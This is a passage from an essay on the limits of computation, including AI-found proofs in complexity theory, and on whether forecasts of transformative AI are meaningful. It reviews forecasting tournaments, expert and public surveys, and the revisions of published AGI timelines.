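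Nielsen wrote that computer scientists had proved that even a cleverer solver could not find an efficient shortcut, whether it used an ordinary or a quantum computer. He was right about ordinary computers. A method is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The proof relies on a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, which can be explained with an imaginary contrary program. This program reads the text of any other program, runs that other program on that same text for an exponentially long but limited time, and returns the opposite answer. If some efficient program always agreed with the contrary one, then when given its own text it would have to return the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. An efficient method for Succinct Circuit Value would make it possible to write an efficient program that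 always agreed with the contrary one, so no such method exists.

This proof does not extend to quantum computers. The contrary program has time to run any efficient ordinary program, but the known ways of simulating an efficient quantum program can exceed any fixed exponential time limit. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Lance Fortnow notes that an ordinary computer can do whatever a quantum computer can do efficiently, using a modest amount of memory, though perhaps very slowly. An efficient quantum method for Nielsen's problem would therefore mean that a modest amount of memory is enough for everything ordinary computers can do in exponential time. That would astonish most researchers, but the 1965 theorem does not rule it out, so Nielsen's quantum limit is better described as a conjecture.

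AI has since proved a different kind of limit on quantum computers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that in November 2026 AI proved a conjecture he had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The result rules out enormous quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about huge sets of random bits. It does not rule them out for problems with more structure, so it does not answer Nielsen's question.

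### How a conjectured limit failed

Forecasters take a much larger risk when they rely on a conjectured limit, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis became an example of this in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. For example, a party host might have to invite Ann, invite Bob or leave out Carol, and also meet a thousand similar conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra possible guests would double the work, even for a superintelligence.

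Many computer scientists used this hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to argue that other problems are hard. Fortnow himself wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, AI refuted both versions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which is roughly

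2^(n × f), where f is proportional to log log n / √(log n)

As n grows, f shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

Anyone who used the hypothesis in 2025 to say what a superintelligence could never do would have been wrong within two years. But the practical consequences are tiny, because f shrinks extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ choices and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat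 the programs people already use for these puzzles.

Fortnow points out that a false assumption can have true implications, so the refutation also left many of the supposed consequences intact. For example, the new algorithm does not speed up the traveling salesman problem, which is the problem of finding the shortest route through n cities. The best general method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many choices.

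Forecasters should look closely at why people believed in a conjectured limit. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier on several such beliefs. For each, he listed that many people had tried and failed to find a fast method, which he thought worth noting but not mathematical evidence. This reason is an especially weak guide to what a superintelligence could do, because decades of human failure show what people find hard, and a superintelligence is by definition better than people at finding things.

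Experts can also be too optimistic about what is possible. The method students learn for multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes n³ multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the number of steps could be reduced almost to n². In November 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that this is impossible for methods that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For tables with 10,000 rows, the students' method takes a trillion multiplications, and no mind will ever find a method of this kind that takes fewer than half a billion multiplications or divisions. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) cautions that nobody has proved the same limit for computers that work directly on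 the individual bits of the numbers.

The biggest open question of this kind is whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes at most 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group. If P equals NP, a superintelligence might find designs and proofs about as easily as people can check them.

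Most experts think that P does not equal NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 97 percent before the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell and at 95 percent afterward. He raised it to 96 percent when AI proved a related conjecture in algebra, and he now feels that a proof is not far off. Fortnow is also confident that P does not equal NP, but he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

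A proof that P differs from NP would be less useful to forecasters than they might hope, because it would concern the hardest cases of a problem as the cases get larger. Fortnow notes that P could differ from NP while existing programs still work well on the problems people care about. Nielsen admitted in 1998 that limits like these were arguably not very interesting. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop after a singularity, since their development is hard to forecast even in existing societies.

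## Is forecasting transformative AI meaningful?

Proofs like Shannon's support a few firm predictions, but people mostly want to know when AI will reach some ability and what it will do to their jobs, wealth and safety. Nobody can prove the answers, so people ask forecasters. Many of the forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often give exact-looking percentages, and readers can fairly ask whether these mean anything.

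### What makes a forecast meaningful

A forecast needs a question that somebody can later settle. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and more than 1,300 people together put the chance at 96 percent. The site defines a match by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Exams are easy to mark, but a machine could pass them all and still be unable to do a physicist's job. Forecasts that avoid narrow tests are harder to settle. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The essay gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise definition and earlier predictions that people could check along the way. It puts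 the chance at about 6 percent under its own definition.

The Brier score measures how close a forecast came to the outcome, but a good score may be easy to get. Anyone can score almost perfectly by saying each morning that no pandemic will start that day. Forecasters show skill only if they beat naive rules, such as predicting that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

Even an accurate forecast is useless to people who would act the same way without it. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting whenever the chance of a disaster is above 1 percent. The decision then depends on whether the chance is 0.4 or 3 percent, but not on whether it is 3 or 12 percent.

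### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can defend a probability with past cases, a theory or a personal track record, and they held that none of these supports an estimate of extinction risk from AI.

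An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For extinction from AI, people have suggested reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They granted that lacking a good reference class is a matter of degree. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could still compare the case with failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much less like anything in the past.

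A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is far less certain, and it doesn't help predict whether people will keep control.

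The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record, but being good at predicting elections wouldn't make someone's unsupported claim that aliens will land within a year believable. Narayanan and Kapoor also described a statistical problem. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet they calculated that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better Brier score.

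That number depends heavily on the setup, in which the two people forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them almost equally, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with less than a 1 percent chance, roughly a thousand would be enough. A tournament about rare events could therefore expose forecasters who exaggerate rare risks, though skill at forecasting floods and bank failures might not carry over to AI. A stronger objection is that transformative AI has no reference class.

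The estimates also vary widely. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that such estimates are too high, because people who think AI is very powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about it are more likely to take up forecasting.

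Their objection is much narrower than strong unpredictability. They accept extinction forecasts as academic work, and they think people can forecast AI milestones, such as test scores, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on an estimate that nobody can justify to those people.

The objection fits Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society. They rejected the view of AI as akin to a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

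### The forecasters' replies

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. The first argument is convincing for questions that people can settle within a few years, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast.

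Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. They wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The criticism is fair, though it doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to allow development, and allowing it makes sense only if the risk is acceptable.

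Another commenter raised a problem for both sides, which is that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk. With asteroids, the government can start from the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making a product that works. Even with an estimate that AI has a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, a government would not know how far any law would lower that chance.

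Narayanan (2026) has since qualified his view. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that treating AI as a normal technology is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no achievement in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Since a singularity would be such a discontinuity, his framework yields few predictions about the world after one. The boldest forecasters have moved in the other direction, and in November 2026 some of them put the chance of superhuman AI arriving before 2028 at about 50%.

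### What the 2022 tournament found

Narayanan and Kapoor considered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Few participants changed their minds.

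By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) or similar tests. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
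| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, while answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. But the four failures aren't independent. All four results depended on how fast AI improved over the same three years, so anyone who misjudged that speed was likely to miss on all of them.

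Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Both overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Correcting the AI forecasts by assuming that all technology moves faster than forecasters expect would have made these climate forecasts worse.

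Individual forecasters did not beat either of two naive rules, that nothing changes or that the trend continues. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Continuing a trend for three years is also much safer than continuing it for sixty, as von Foerster's population formula showed.

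The scores weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments and support another. They argued that anyone who gives the extinction estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because specialists usually forecast worse. In this tournament, the specialists did about as well as the superforecasters overall, and better on AI. But participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to how large they thought the long-run risks were, so we can't use short-run scores to decide whose extinction estimate to trust.

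Some of the next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

### Todd's scorecard

The most recent broad comparison, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), covers 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd. It found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The table shows the main forecasts, several of which come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey that Todd joined.

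| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming) at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
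| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In the software tasks row, task length is the time a skilled person would need. The revenue figures are annualized (one month's revenue times 12).

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026, 28 years earlier, that its AI had solved one of the prize problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7 percent. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was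 one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd traced his errors to two causes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also misread benchmark scores. When scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10 percent three years later, while continued doubling gives 32 percent.

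The scorecard has several weaknesses. Todd chose the forecasts himself, after arguing in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he did not apply the same scoring rule to everyone. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies was still open and may turn out to be too high. Scores can also jump when a benchmark is small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 33 percent on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2030, and that a model scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems.

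Forecasts made about a year ahead did better. In Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasters expected 60 percent on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and AI reached 72.6. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, AI scored 82 percent, 20 points above the forecast. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix software bugs, was too high: forecasters expected 88 percent, and AI scored 81. The longer forecasts probably missed by more because small errors in the assumed speed of progress compound over several years.

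### Dates that keep moving

Forecasters who often revise their dates are easier to follow than surveys, because readers can see how each person responded to new evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that a group's average can move simply because different people are answering. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published an unusually full record of its forecasts. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The table gives the dates by which its two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was a 50 percent chance of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

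| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Several newspapers exaggerated how much later the forecast moved between April 2025 and January 2026. AI 2027 used 2027 because its authors thought it the single most likely year, while the newer figures were medians. The median is later than the most likely year because the technology might take decades. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared.

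In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecast dates about a year and a half earlier. The length of software tasks that AI can do was doubling faster than previously estimated, every four months instead of every five and a half in Kokotajlo's revised estimate. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length AI would need to reach to automate coding, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. This second change reflected a new judgment about what the data meant more than a new trend, and with a four-month doubling time it alone brings the date forward by log₂(3) × 4, or about six months.

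In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecast dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added two forecasting methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on the three months it had spent inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

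All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They meant an AI that a company would choose to use alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

### Learning or noise?

Forecasters can reasonably change their forecasts, but if they use all their evidence, they should not be able to predict the direction of the next change. If they could, they would make it immediately. Lifland's median forecast moved from 2060 to 2031 between 2021 and April 2025 without ever moving later, which suggests that he learned too slowly. In 2021 he was discounting early dates because he thought the field attracted people who believed in them. By July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters had "badly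 underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU.

Noisy forecasts move back and forth too much. Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability p on a yes-or-no question and keeps revising it until the answer is known. If the revisions reflect real evidence, their squares should add up, on average over many questions, to p(1 − p). For a starting probability of 50 percent, that is 0.25. A revision of 10 percentage points contributes 0.01, so a forecaster who switches between 50 and 60 percent every month reaches a total of 0.25 in 25 months without getting any closer to an answer. To apply this test to Kokotajlo and Lifland, we would need their probabilities for one fixed question at every revision, and even then a single question would not prove much. In 2025 they moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. This looks like noise, though they gave specific reasons for both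 changes.

The November revision looks more like learning, if METR's estimate is right. Suppose a forecaster was 80 percent confident in the August model, which gave the observed speed-up a 4 percent chance, and 20 percent confident in a faster model, which gave it a 40 percent chance. Multiplying the confidence in each model by the chance it gave the speed-up yields 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the August model and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the faster one. The forecaster should therefore raise their confidence in the faster model from 20 percent to 0.08 / (0.032 + 0.08), or about 71 percent.

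Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubted that AI was causing most of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to lose 40 percent of staff, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would speed up progress by itself.

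Tadepalli's best objection is that METR measured only progress in AI research. An AI that surpasses every AI researcher might still lack the data to match the best surgeons or diplomats, and METR's evidence does not help predict whether it would. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is therefore better supported than the forecast that AI will surpass top experts in every field before 2028.

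The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting to METR's report and others were catching up on evidence they had ignored for months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warned that small differences in acceleration can move a date dramatically.

### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons included METR's report and AI's progress in fields such as mathematics, where people can check the answers.

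Two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The gap between 2030 and 2040 overstates their disagreement, because AI could match the best experts in every field well before it took over all work.

Erdil and Kokotajlo, who debated each other on Patel's podcast, both estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20 percent and Kokotajlo more than 50. Whether the explosion happens won't settle who is the better forecaster. Someone who trusts them equally now, and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50 percent, should favor Kokotajlo's view by 5 to 2 if it happens and Erdil's by 8 to 5 if it doesn't.

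Smaller predictions can add evidence sooner. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then.

### Abilities and their effects

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low, although *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Its revenue forecasts were too low. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

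The record on jobs and economic growth is much thinner. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or output by now, but the no-change rule predicts the same, so this is little evidence of skill. Surveys also cover later effects. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects new workers to remain around 7 percent of hires at 15 leading technology companies through 2040, but nobody can fully score that forecast for years.

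An accurate forecast of AI's abilities is not enough to predict their effects. Someone who learned in 2024 how good AI would be at mathematics within two years might easily have expected mass unemployment by then. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) forecasts superintelligence by 2030 but also thinks today's models can't automate all office work because they still lack basic learning abilities.

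Politics and culture have been even harder to forecast. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write out their reasoning and then become agents, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised his forecast as almost entirely right. But Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) pointed out that most of Kokotajlo's political and cultural forecasts failed, including a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the country's leading companies still compete. Nardo's explanation is that people can forecast AI's abilities by extending a steady trend, but there is no such trend for how a president will react or whether two countries will negotiate. Forecasters have so far been most accurate about AI's abilities, which will matter less than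 politics if Nardo is right that politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out.

None of these scores tests a forecast about the world after a singularity, because they all come from a world in which people still make the laws and run the companies. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe only current technology. Even a forecaster who correctly named the month in which AI surpassed every human expert would only have shown a good understanding of the years before it, and we would still have little reason to trust their account of the years after.

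## Can the public predict what advanced AI will do to society?

AI experts and superforecasters make most of the published forecasts about AI, but they are a tiny share of the people it will affect. Ordinary people may know things about its effects that specialists don't, because they will help decide how far people rely on AI at work, at home and on the road. Todd found that the public and superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. But he mostly scored forecasts of what AI can do, and people might be better at judging how it will affect their own lives.

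### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

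Most people in the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the population of the United States, so if young men make up 5 percent of the group but 10 percent of the population, each young man's answer counts double. This can correct for age or education, but not for whatever makes some people willing to answer long surveys about AI, so the group probably follows the news more closely than most Americans do.

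In the first three rounds of questions, the public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons and more in 21 percent. For example, 23 percent of the experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. AI scored 94 percent on it in September 2026, so most people in both groups were wrong.

The public's forecasts were not always the lowest. Driverless cars made 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. For the end of 2030, the median expert forecast 20 percent, the median member of the public 12 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

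The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The table shows the main results that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives for all three groups. The task lengths are for software tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact of AI by 2040 (scale up to 10) | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
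| The same people's answer nine months earlier | 7.18 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| Longest task AI can do at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share expecting a positive overall impact on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Share expecting AI to make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

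The first two rows use the election forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 9 or 10, roughly equivalent to transformative AI, by 2040. Superforecasters gave it 31.5 percent, and the public was more cautious. During nine months of fast progress in AI, the superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 and the public raised theirs by 0.07.

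The institute also asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Headlines about "AGI by 2050" tend to omit that the date is conditional. Combining the experts' two medians gives only about a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) that it will happen by 2050. The institute's summary includes no date from the public.

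### A share of votes reported as a probability

In LEAP's first wave, panelists read three descriptions of AI in 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute wrongly reported as a 23 percent chance of that outcome.

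A share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win. Suppose a panelist expects 85 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20 percent to choose it otherwise. If the panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, the best answer to the institute's question is

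0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 35 percent

Under the same assumptions, a panelist who answers 23 percent thinks rapid progress has only about a 5 percent chance. Nobody can work backward like this from the real answers, because panelists had different opinions of their colleagues and some misread the question, including one superforecaster who admitted it.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and the announcement after commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the mistake. According to the corrected text, the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid description.

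The odd wording lets the institute score the forecasts, because anyone will be able to count the panel's votes in 2030 even if people disagree about how rapid progress has been. The eighth wave's question about AI that outperforms professionals also relies on the panel's verdict, but it asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree. Its answers really are probabilities, though they still depend on what people think of the panel as well as what they think of AI.

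Critics also objected to the descriptions. Even in the slow description, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots in some homes could load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have made this much progress seem like the minimum. A coauthor of the report replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some people thought the slow description had already come true.

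This kind of framing can greatly change people's answers. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent when asked for a percentage. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The disputed question was one of 18 in LEAP's first report, so the error does not overturn the general finding that the public expects slower progress. But a small gap between two groups' answers is weak evidence of a real difference if a change of wording could produce a much larger gap.

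### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

The widest gap between the public and insiders appears in two surveys that Anthropic ran in August 2026, which *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare American adults with the company's staff. Among the adults, 39 percent expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the responding staff. More than half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, but only 5 percent of American workers expect this of their own work.

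According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll. Between 12 and 21 percent of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. The 39 percent is therefore a share of the people who gave an opinion, or between 31 and 34 percent of everyone asked. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the figure had risen to 44 percent.

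Most adults may already be wrong about this. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which is arguably a Nobel-level discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the public's lower forecasts come from expecting slower improvement. The groups also differ in how much time AI saves them at work. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 percent say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. People who have seen AI do most of a job will find it easier to imagine AI doing all of it.

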